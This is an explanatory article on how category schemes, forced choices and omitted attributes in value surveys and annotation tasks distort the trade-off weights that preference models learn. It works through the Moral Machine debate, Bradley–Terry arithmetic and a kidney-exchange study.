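# How the categories offered in value surveys and labelling tasks shape the preferences AI learns

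## How survey answers become learned preferences

AI developers often need to know what people value, such as which of two chatbot answers they think is better or which patient they think should receive a scarce organ. They usually find out by showing many respondents a fixed set of options and fitting a statistical model to the answers. The designer's choice of options can affect the result. For example, respondents to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, favoured the young over the old by a wide margin, but the survey gave them no way to answer that age should not count.

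A survey or labelling task's *category scheme* is the full set of attributes, labels and permitted answers it offers. An *attribute* is a described feature on which the options differ, such as a patient's age, and its *levels* are the values it can take. A category scheme can create a trade-off that respondents would reject if asked about it directly, or hide one that they care about. A model trained on the answers may then learn the created trade-off or fail to learn the hidden one.

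### From question to model

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual procedure with a question about kidney allocation. A respondent is shown two patients who both need the one available kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life from the transplant. The respondent says which patient should get the kidney, then moves on to another pair. A question that asks which of two options is better is called a *pairwise comparison*.

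By this point, the designer has reduced each patient to a list of four numbers and left out everything else about them. The analyst next assumes that the respondent has a utility function, a rule that turns each list into a single score, and that the respondent picks the patient with the higher score. (Keswani and colleagues point out that this does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, since the rule can give weight to things like a patient's past misbehaviour.) A computer then searches a family of possible rules for the one that best reproduces the recorded answers. In the linear family, which is common, each attribute has a weight and the score is the weighted sum. The purpose of fitting a rule is to let a system apply it to patients whom no respondent ever saw.

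Data for language models follows much the same path. Labellers read two responses to a request and click on the better one, or read a comment and attach a label to it. The screens, wording, labels and question order they use make up the *annotation instrument*.

The answers that respondents are allowed to give matter as well as the attributes. A *forced choice* requires the respondent to pick one of the options shown, with no way to say "equal", "neither" or "undecided". An *indecision option* lets the respondent decline to rank them, with an added answer such as "treat equally" or "flip a coin". Researchers use both formats on language models too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes two states of the world to a model and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares that format with one that adds the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

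### The Bradley–Terry model

Real answers are noisy. The same person may choose differently on two days, and different people disagree. Analysts therefore usually predict how often respondents will choose an option. The standard tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, and a higher score means a higher chance that respondents choose that option. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

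P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

When the options have attributes, the analyst replaces each score with a weighted sum. Write w1, w2 and so on for the weights, and D1, D2 and so on for the amounts by which A exceeds B on each attribute. The formula becomes

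P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1·D1 + w2·D2 + …)))

Each w is a *trade-off weight*, the number the fitted model assigns to an attribute. Analysts read these weights as showing how much of one thing people would give up for another. If a year of waiting has weight 0.10 and a year of life gained has weight 0.05, one year of waiting counts as much in the model as two years of life gained. The ratio between weights is easier to interpret than their sizes, because all the weights shrink together when respondents answer more erratically.

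Developers of chat models use the same formula with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. This network is the *reward model*: a model trained on human preference data to score the outputs of another model during training. It takes a request and a response and returns a score r. For each recorded comparison, training adjusts the network to reduce

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ]

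which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The chat model then trains to produce responses that score highly. Nobody writes down a list of attributes here. The network picks up whatever features separate chosen responses from rejected ones, whether that is accuracy, politeness or mere length, and the category scheme enters through the question that labellers answer and the answers open to them.

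### Ties that turn into rankings

Suppose that 100 respondents must choose which of two patients, one young and one older, should receive a kidney. Sixty think the two have an equal claim, 25 favour the young patient and 15 favour the older one. If the sixty pick at random, the young patient wins by about 55 to 45, and the Bradley–Terry score for youth is 0.20. But the sixty may all break the tie by age, the only difference they can see, and pick the young patient. The count is then 85 to 15 and the score rises to 1.73, although the sixty still think the patients have an equal claim.

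Some evidence suggests that people do break ties in this systematic way. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes experiments in which participants first adjusted pairs of options until they valued both equally. The options included baseball players, described by batting average and home runs, and typists, described by speed and accuracy. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched, and tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute rather than choosing at random. A model fitted to those choices would show a clear preference between options that the participants had adjusted to be equal in value.

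An indecision option lets people report a tie, but the analyst still has to decide how to count it. Dropping the sixty "equal" answers leaves 25 out of 40 for the young patient and a score of 0.51, more than twice the score from random picking. Counting each "equal" answer as half a vote for either side brings the score back to 0.20. Papers often report this decision deep in the methods section. *Mind the Gap*, for instance, ranks the values that models state by their win rates over decisive comparisons only, so answers of "Equal Preference" and "Depends" do not count towards those rates. Even an exact 50–50 split is ambiguous in forced-choice data, because it could come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong and opposite views.

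### Attributes left off the list

An *omitted attribute* is a feature that matters to respondents but the designer does not show, so its influence is attributed to features that are shown. The size of this effect can be derived from the Bradley–Terry formula in a few lines.

Let x be an attribute that respondents see and z one that they do not. Suppose that their true score for an option is b·x + c·z, where b is the true weight on the shown attribute and c is the true weight on the omitted one. If A exceeds B by Dx on the shown attribute and by Dz on the omitted one, the difference in true score is

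b·Dx + c·Dz

Respondents cannot see Dz, so they fill it in from what they know of the world. Suppose they assume that each unit of difference in x brings a difference of d in z, so that Dz = d·Dx. The difference that drives their choices is then

b·Dx + c·d·Dx = (b + c·d)·Dx

The designer's model contains a single term, w·Dx, and it matches the answers exactly when

w = b + c·d

When respondents assume that the options also differ on an attribute the survey omits, the learned weight on the shown attribute equals its true weight plus the omitted attribute's weight times the assumed difference. Econometricians call the same result in ordinary regression omitted-variable bias.

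For example, a survey might show only whether a patient is young or older, with x equal to 1 for the young patient and 0 for the older one. The respondents give no weight to youth itself, so b is 0. They give a weight of 0.05 to each year of life a patient stands to gain, and they assume that the young patient will gain 40 more years than the older one. The learned weight on youth is therefore 0 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.0, and the model predicts that 88% will choose the young patient, which matches the survey result.

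A hospital then applies the model to a young patient with a second serious illness, who would gain 5 years of life, and an older patient who would gain 15. If respondents knew these figures, the score difference would be 0.05 × (5 − 15) = −0.5, and 38% of them would choose the young patient. The learned model does not include life years, so it still calculates a difference of 2.0 and predicts that 88% would choose the young patient.

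Checking the model against fresh answers to the same survey would not expose the error, because those answers rest on the same assumption and also come out at 88%. Quite different sets of values produce identical survey data, as long as b + 40c equals 2:

| True weight on youth | True weight per life year | Choose the young patient in the survey | Choose the young patient when the gains are 5 and 15 years |
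|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 88% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 88% | 68% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

Only a question that shows life years and varies them separately from age can distinguish these rows. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) attributes a related, more general result to Armstrong and Mindermann, which is that an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and how rational they are from their behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

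The learned weight is a reasonable shorthand if young patients really do gain about 40 more years, because a rule that favours them will then usually agree with what respondents want. But the rule fails for patients whose age doesn't predict their benefit in the usual way, and it carries over any mistake in the respondents' beliefs. If the real average difference were 10 years, the appropriate weight would be 0.5, and 62% of respondents would choose the young patient. The derivation also supposes that all respondents assume the same number of extra years. If half assume 20 and half assume 60, 84% choose the young patient and the learned weight is about 1.67.

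Choosing the questions more cleverly does not fix the problem. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents to test active learning, which uses earlier answers to pick the most informative next pair. In some scenarios, the respondent and the model used different sets of features. When the mismatch between them was large, active learning did about as well as asking random questions.

Respondents may also not fill in the missing attribute at all. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) warns that people may overlook attributes they aren't shown in contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner air. In the kidney example, d and the learned weight would then both be 0, and the model would predict an even split for every pair, even though the respondents care about life years.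 The same paper cites an experiment by Slovic and McPhillamy in which a minor attribute gained weight because every option had a clear description of it, while descriptions of other attributes were incomplete. So listing an attribute may raise its weight even when it doesn't stand in for anything else.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers should first explore which attributes matter to people, then describe the options in those terms. One way to explore them is *open-ended elicitation*, which means asking people to state their values or criteria in their own words before they see any list.

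### How a list divides its subject

The number of entries a subject gets can also change its weight. Suppose respondents divide 100 points among health, income and the environment, and many of them have no strong view and spread the points evenly. Each of these respondents gives the environment about 33 points. If the designer splits the environment into air, water and wildlife, an even spread across the five entries gives each one 20 points, so the environment gets 60 in total.

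The same arithmetic applies to rating forms. If a form averages one score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each counts for half of the total. If the designer splits harmlessness into insults, dangerous advice and breaches of privacy and averages all four scores, harmlessness counts for three quarters, even if the labellers' opinions haven't changed.

People seem to value parts and wholes inconsistently. Gregory and colleagues describe a finding by Kahneman and Knetsch that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area of Ontario as in all the lakes of the province. A researcher who asked about each area separately and added up the answers would get a total far above the answer for the whole province. Kahneman and Knetsch thought that respondents were paying for a sense of moral satisfaction, which a small cause provides about as well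 as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had no well-defined money value for the lakes. On either explanation, the total would depend heavily on the size of the areas the researcher chose to ask about.

Researchers can directly measure the effect of changing categories with a *bridge study*, in which they code the same records, or ask the same people, under an old and a new category scheme and compare the results. The comparison shows how much the results change, but not which scheme comes closer to what people want.

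### Whether the preferences exist before the question

The derivation above treats b and c as facts about respondents, which a survey measures well or badly. Psychologists and economists have argued over that assumption for decades. In a 1991 paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions. At one end, people have articulated values on whatever a researcher might ask about. At the other, they have only basic values and must work out an answer to all but the most familiar questions. Slovic's paper opens with a joke, used earlier by Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, with whom Slovic sides, says they are nothing until he calls them.

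The case for existing preferences starts from economic theory, which assumes that a person can rank all the options consistently, however the question is asked. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes a version of this view in health economics, where researchers treat tastes as stable and beyond dispute, and can take the results of a representative survey as the population's preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared conveying preferences to an AI agent by writing a prompt with conveying them by making choices. Choices did better, and as few as two matched the predictive value of a written prompt, which would be hard to explain if people made up each answer on the spot. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that constructing preferences when asked often plays an important role, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects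 only people's difficulty in judging absolute amounts and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available.

The opposing case rests on experiments in which people's preferences reverse when the type of question changes. Slovic's paper describes one that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5. Participants chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put the higher price on the second bet, as did 87% of those who had chosen the first. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this result. The reversals persisted when they added incentives, let participants say they were indifferent and had economists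 run the sessions.

A road safety study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic bears more directly on trade-off weights. Of two programmes, X saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When respondents chose between them, 67% chose X. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose X. A Bradley–Terry model would place X about 0.7 above the other programme if fitted to the actual choices, but about 3.2 below it if fitted to the implied ones.

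Those who think people already have preferences before being asked can point to markets. Slovic acknowledges that two later studies eliminated preference reversals between bets, in settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These results may not help much with moral surveys, where a respondent typically answers each dilemma once and never learns of a mistake. The people in those studies may also have formed their preferences during the repetition. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, similarly argues that stable preferences and construction can coexist. The disagreement is partly about definitions. According to *Values and preferences*, whether people construct a preference depends on what "constructed" means, and if it means only that context has some influence, they always do.

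A third view, between the two camps, is that people hold firm basic values but no ready-made weights. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people must build specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues they find. An older experiment by the same three researchers, which Gregory and colleagues report, illustrates this. Respondents rated how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss, which was a million dollars for one group and ten thousand for the other. The average multiple for a death from alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, and across all the causes the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. The groups therefore agreed closely on which deaths were worse and by what proportion,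 but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of about 100.

This middle view fits the evidence best. It explains why some choices predict others and why trade-off weights change with the question format. It also changes what we can expect from a survey. Gregory and colleagues compare the designer to an architect who helps build a defensible statement of value, rather than an archaeologist who digs one up. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) accordingly propose a "building code" for this work. Walasek and Brown (2023) raise a more radical doubt, arguing that no general psychological scale exists on which people could value all options and their attributes. If they are right, some trade-off weights would describe nothing in the respondent.

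*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this argument to the comparisons that train reward models. It argues that people draw on whichever considerations are salient when they answer, so their answers can change when other considerations come to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an AI system that interacts with people helps form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. If the middle view is right, larger samples will reduce the noise in a learned weight but will not remove the category scheme's effect on it, because every respondent works out an answer from the same list.

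## The Moral Machine: forced choices about whom a car should spare

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid killing someone. A team based mainly at the MIT Media Lab launched the site in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Two psychologists later asked similar questions but also let people answer that the car should treat everyone equally. Comparing the results shows unusually directly how forcing a choice affects people's answers.

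### The dilemmas

In each dilemma, the car either stays on course or swerves, and each outcome kills one group and spares the other. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and a session has 13 dilemmas. Each group contains one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

The category scheme has nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of these six attributes and one that is fully random. The other three attributes describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The software varies these three at random in the 12 dilemmas that test character attributes.

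In a gender dilemma, the Moral Machine pairs each male character with a female character of the same type, such as a male doctor with a female doctor or a boy with a girl. In an age dilemma, it pairs each younger character with an older one of the same gender. For social status, the designers sorted characters into three levels of perceived social value, with the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom and executives, doctors and the pregnant woman at the top. They said they did not endorse this ranking. The published status result uses only homeless people and executives.

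A respondent who thinks gender should not count cannot say so, but can still base their choices on a situational attribute, for example by always letting the car go straight.

### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with a statistic called the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over all the other attributes. For age,

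AMCE = P(spare the group, if young) − P(spare the group, if elderly)

Because the software sets the other attributes at random, they balance out across millions of dilemmas, and the analyst can read the effect of age from a simple difference. (The team reweighted the data where the software had not shown all levels equally often.)

The AMCE for age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and the older group. Every age dilemma sets one group against the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to odds of 2.9 to 1, or a score difference of 1.07. The weakest preference was for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47.

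The two strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and the preference for sparing the young came third. The rest, in descending order of strength, were for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course. Awad and colleagues called the effects for women, athletes and executives weaker but clear.

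The size of an AMCE depends partly on which pairs the designers include. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve five of the six character effects and raise the three situational ones. Because age cannot affect a choice between two groups of the same age, the age effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if no respondent changed their mind.

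In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues wrote that this rule clashed with the preference they had found for sparing the young. They did not think policymakers had to follow the public, but they warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children. The warning assumes that the public wants cars to consider age.

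### Adding an "equal" answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment, because every question presupposes that the car will treat people unequally. They ran three studies to find out what people choose when equal treatment is an option.

Study 1 drew on quasi-representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. Of about 3,000 participants, Bigman and Gray excluded 647 who failed attention checks, under preregistered rules. They randomly assigned the remaining 2,352 to two groups. Both groups answered the same eight questions, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. The forced group (n = 1,129) had to choose between two answers, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other group (n = 1,223) had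 a third option, which in this example was for self-driving cars to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

The forced group's answers closely matched the worldwide Moral Machine results. The other group could also answer "equally", which was its most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. The contrast was largest on the gender question, where 87.7% of the forced group saved women and 97.9% of the other group chose "equally".

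A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give women odds of 0.877 to 0.123, or 7.1 to 1, and a score advantage of 1.96. When respondents could also answer "equal", only 2.1% of them, about 26 people, favoured either gender. Even if all 26 favoured women, counting each "equal" answer as half a vote for each side would give odds of 1.04 to 1 and a score advantage of 0.04. If the analyst dropped the "equal" answers and the 26 split in the same proportion as the forced group, the odds would again be 7.1 to 1.

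The two groups contained different people, but random assignment makes them comparable. At least 85.6% of respondents (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would therefore have saved women when forced to choose and chosen equality when offered it. If they had broken the tie at random, the forced result would have been close to 50%. Instead, like the participants in Slovic's matching experiments, they seem to have settled it systematically by the one difference they were shown.

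In the forced group, the gap between sparing women and sparing men was 75 percentage points. The gender gap in the Moral Machine was smaller than its age gap, which was 49 points. One plausible reason is that Bigman and Gray's respondents could choose only by gender, while Moral Machine users could also consider a traffic light or the car's course. The samples and the type of question also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

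Study 2 tested whether people liked the third answer only because it did not mention killing. The third answer was now that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Among 843 Americans from an online panel, 92.6% chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

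In study 3, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. This result supports Bigman and Gray's general claim, but it also comes from a forced choice, and the question bundles several attributes together, so neither option matched the view of a respondent who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status.

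### The original team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accepted that how preferences are measured can affect the result, and that their users could not say that an attribute should be ignored, but they made three objections.

One criticism was that the first two answers in study 1 mention killing and the third does not, which makes the third look more attractive. The third answer could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The change of wording in study 2 had already lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

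The wording may not explain the whole drop, since study 2 used a convenience sample from one country and study 1 used stratified samples from two. The share fell from 77.3% to 61.1% for age, but by only about 5 points for gender, where it stayed above 90%. The objection is therefore much weaker for gender than for age.

The team also argued that people could have ignored an attribute in practice. They said that someone who wanted the car to be blind to age could choose by other features, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have vanished. The first claim is right, but the second overstates what an average can show. Suppose a share q of decisions ignored age and all the rest favoured the young. The decisions that ignored age add nothing to the AMCE, so it equals 1 − q, and the observed 0.49 gives q = 0.51. The published result is therefore compatible with about half of all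 decisions ignoring age, but also with everybody moderately preferring the young.

The third objection rested on unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, users could agree to "help us better understand" their decisions, and then saw one slider for each attribute. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could express equality by moving it to the middle. The reply reports the final positions for 585,531 users:

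| Attribute | Favoured in the dilemmas | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Humans |
| Number | More over fewer | More |
| Age | Young over elderly | Young |
| Law | Lawful over unlawful | Lawful |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Equal |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Equal |
| Gender | Women over men | Equal |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | Equal |
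| Intervention | Staying over swerving | Equal |

Awad and colleagues concluded that the slider responses confirmed the dilemma results, and that the two differed clearly only on social status. They suggested that the dilemma answers on status may have reflected an implicit bias that users would not want anyone to act on.

However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, taken from the dilemmas the user had just answered under forced choice, so the sliders are not an independent check. A user who left a slider alone confirmed the estimate. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only 190,862, about a third of the total, moved the least-used one. The reply also shows the results for only the users who moved the sliders, and the pattern is the same. That is a better test, but people who adjust a number they have been given often stay too close to it.

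The people who used the sliders may also differ from other participants. They had finished a session and volunteered for more questions, and they made up about a quarter of all participants. People who found the choices objectionable may have left before that point. However, Awad and colleagues had found in 2018 that the dilemma results barely changed when they looked only at sessions followed by the survey. How users understood the sliders is less clear. The 2018 article describes them as a way for users to edit a summary of their decisions and report how important each attribute had been, so someone could correctly report having favoured women without wanting cars to do so.

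These problems mostly push the slider answers towards agreement with the dilemmas, so the equal answers are more informative than the matching ones. For status, users moved the slider away from a starting point that tended to favour executives. The conclusion that there is only one gap between the sliders and the dilemmas also depends on treating a weak preference and a wish for equality as the same result. Equality was the most common answer on five of the nine attributes. The distinction may not matter in a summary of public opinion, but it matters for a car, which has to act on even a slight preference when nothing else separates two people.

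### What "equally" tells the car to do

A car that must hit either a man or a woman needs a rule for choosing, even if it treats them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore distinguish impartiality from a decision rule, since "equally" can refer to either. Impartiality, in a sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, means only that certain considerations do not influence the choice. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between swerving and staying, and all of these rules are impartial.

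These rules both ignore gender, but they can result in different people dying. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside that path, staying on course always kills the woman, while choosing at random gives each an even chance of survival.

Paulo and colleagues asked 102 participants about three pairs: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third answer. The alternation answer, for example, said explicitly that the car would alternate between killing the doctor and killing the homeless person, which largely addresses the complaint about hidden killing. Participants chose the impartial answer in 76.1% of cases when it was to stay on course, 67.0% when it was to choose at random and 61.1% when it was to alternate.

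The differences between the pairs were larger. The impartial answer won 89.5% for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age, and the remaining 58.8% chose to save the child. For gender and age, the three wordings of the third answer compare as follows:

| Third answer | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
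| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The last row comes from a small sample, and Paulo and colleagues caution that the studies differ too much for an exact comparison on age. But the gender results hardly depend on the wording, which gives good reason to think that forced choice created most of the apparent preference for women. Many people do want cars to spare children, and their share rises as the alternative becomes more concrete, so the forced format probably exaggerated a real preference. An indecision option can also understate preferences if its wording is appealing but leaves out the consequences of choosing it.

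### Attributes the website never offered

The Moral Machine's scenarios did not cover race, religion or disability. Bigman and Gray imagine that the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have shown a racial bias, they argue, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They see no reason to read the answers on gender, age and status differently.

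*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice, and that it produces a value system that is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically grounded. A list of every attribute people act on would record their prejudices, but leaving some out means relying on the designers' view of which prejudices are unacceptable. The Moral Machine's designers left out race but included gender and social status.

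The published data also leave out injury and uncertainty, since every outcome is certain death and the car identifies every character without error. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The software had symbols for injury and for an unknown outcome, but only in a separate mode where visitors built their own dilemmas, and the published analysis excludes that mode.

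Some of the missing categories probably affect what the included ones mean. Respondents who spared a child may have been thinking of the years of life at stake, as in the kidney example above, or of a child's helplessness. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) treat age as too unspecific to explain a decision, because it can stand for either vulnerability, which also covers disability, or "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years. Their list of ten attributes therefore includes both, along with moral responsibility, psychological harm and a lottery, and participants can propose additions.

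Even with a longer list, the answers still depended on the format. Gros and colleagues showed traffic scenes to some participants as flat line drawings and to others as 3D animations. Participants who saw the animations gave more priority to physical damage and vulnerability and less to preserving the car, and a larger share of them proposed new attributes.

### From the answers to a model

Edmond Awad has said that the Moral Machine was originally meant to be purely descriptive. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises using its data to judge whether an algorithm acts morally. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the 2018 results as a benchmark. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tests language models on the same nine attributes. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 10,000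 such dilemmas and measures how far their nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are from the human ones. On that measure, a model that ignores gender would score worse than an otherwise identical model that reproduces the human preference for sparing women.

The data have also served to train a decision system. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine users. They described each outcome by 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of the 20 character types. The total number of characters made a twenty-third. For each user, the system fits a list of 23 weights, β, with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that uses the normal curve:

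P(A over B) = Φ(β · (A − B))

Here β · (A − B) is the same weighted sum of differences as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million users into one list. For a new dilemma, it scores each outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

This last step turns weak preferences into firm rules. If 55% of users would spare a woman over an otherwise identical man, the fitted difference in score is only 0.13, but the system spares the woman every time. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that a 0.9 chance that people prefer a young patient to an old one does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. The same caution applies to the 7.1 to 1 odds for women.

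Adding "equal" answers to the data would not have prevented this. Suppose that 97.9% of users have a gender weight of 0 and the other 2.1% have a weight of 1 in favour of women. The average is 0.021, so the system still spares the woman whenever everything else is the same. That would be acceptable if "equal" meant that people did not mind either way, but the wording in Bigman and Gray's second study, that the car should decide without considering personal features, describes a prohibition. A weighted sum can represent indifference to gender, but not an objection to using gender at all.

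The feature list also has no entry for whether the car stays or swerves, although the website varied this in every dilemma. A user who always let the car go straight on was following the impartial rule that Paulo and colleagues' participants liked best, but no weight in the model can represent that rule. Fitting the model would instead attribute that user's choices, about 14 on average, to a preference for whichever characters survived. Over many users, these accidental weights should largely cancel out because the software chose at random who stood in the car's path, so the system would not reflect the rule these users actually followed.

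Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of users' individual models and compared the averaged model's choices with a simulated vote among the individual ones. The two matched 98.2% of the time for choices between two outcomes and 95.1% of the time for choices among ten. This shows that averaging loses little information about the individual models. It doesn't show that those models match what users want, because they all rest on the same features and the same forced choices.

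Averaging also disadvantages minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They treated each group's weights as an arrow whose direction determines how the group ranks outcomes. They showed that the smaller group wins less than its proportionate share of disputed cases, and that its share shrinks as the groups' preferences diverge. For example, their geometry implies that a minority of 25% wins about 20% of disputes when the two arrows are at right angles, and about 9% at 150 degrees.

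Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the choice of features may be contentious. They ask whether gender and profession should help decide who lives, and note that the data lack probabilities and degrees of harm. They present the system as a proof of concept and a last resort, for use when technical and legal constraints leave the decision open. Over time, they hope to add ethical principles that would take precedence over the vote. A rule against weighing gender would fit that design easily, for instance by merging the counts of men and women. But the developers could not get this rule from the 18 million comparisons, because the respondents had no way to ask for it.

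## Kidney allocation: attributes proposed by respondents

The designers of the Moral Machine chose its attributes themselves. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues had the public help choose the attributes. They asked one group of people which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney, then asked a second group to compare patients described by the most popular answers.

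A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two patient-donor pairs can swap, so each donor gives to the other pair's patient, and longer cycles are possible. A computer program looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, for instance when two patients could fill the same place in a swap. In the United States exchange, a committee sets weights that favour some patients over others, a process Freedman and colleagues call ad hoc. They wanted to learn such weights from the public and use them only to break ties. They present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

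### From open answers to three attributes

The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new allocation policy. They then named four attributes that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded those that the existing algorithm already covers, such as medical compatibility. These categories remained:

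| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| General health (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (life expectancy and quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Most respondents did not find race acceptable, so the researchers left it out.

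Respondents did not shape the list alone, because the instructions gave age as an example of an attribute the policy might consider. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably led more people to name age. They chose it because it had come up often in informal trials and already plays some part in allocation policy, and they hoped the effect would be small.

The way the researchers grouped the answers also affected the ranking, because a broad category collects more mentions than a narrow one. If they had counted diet, smoking, drinking and drug use separately, and the 53 mentions of health behaviour had split evenly among them, each would have had about 13 mentions. That is fewer than dependents received, and none of the four would have reached the top three.

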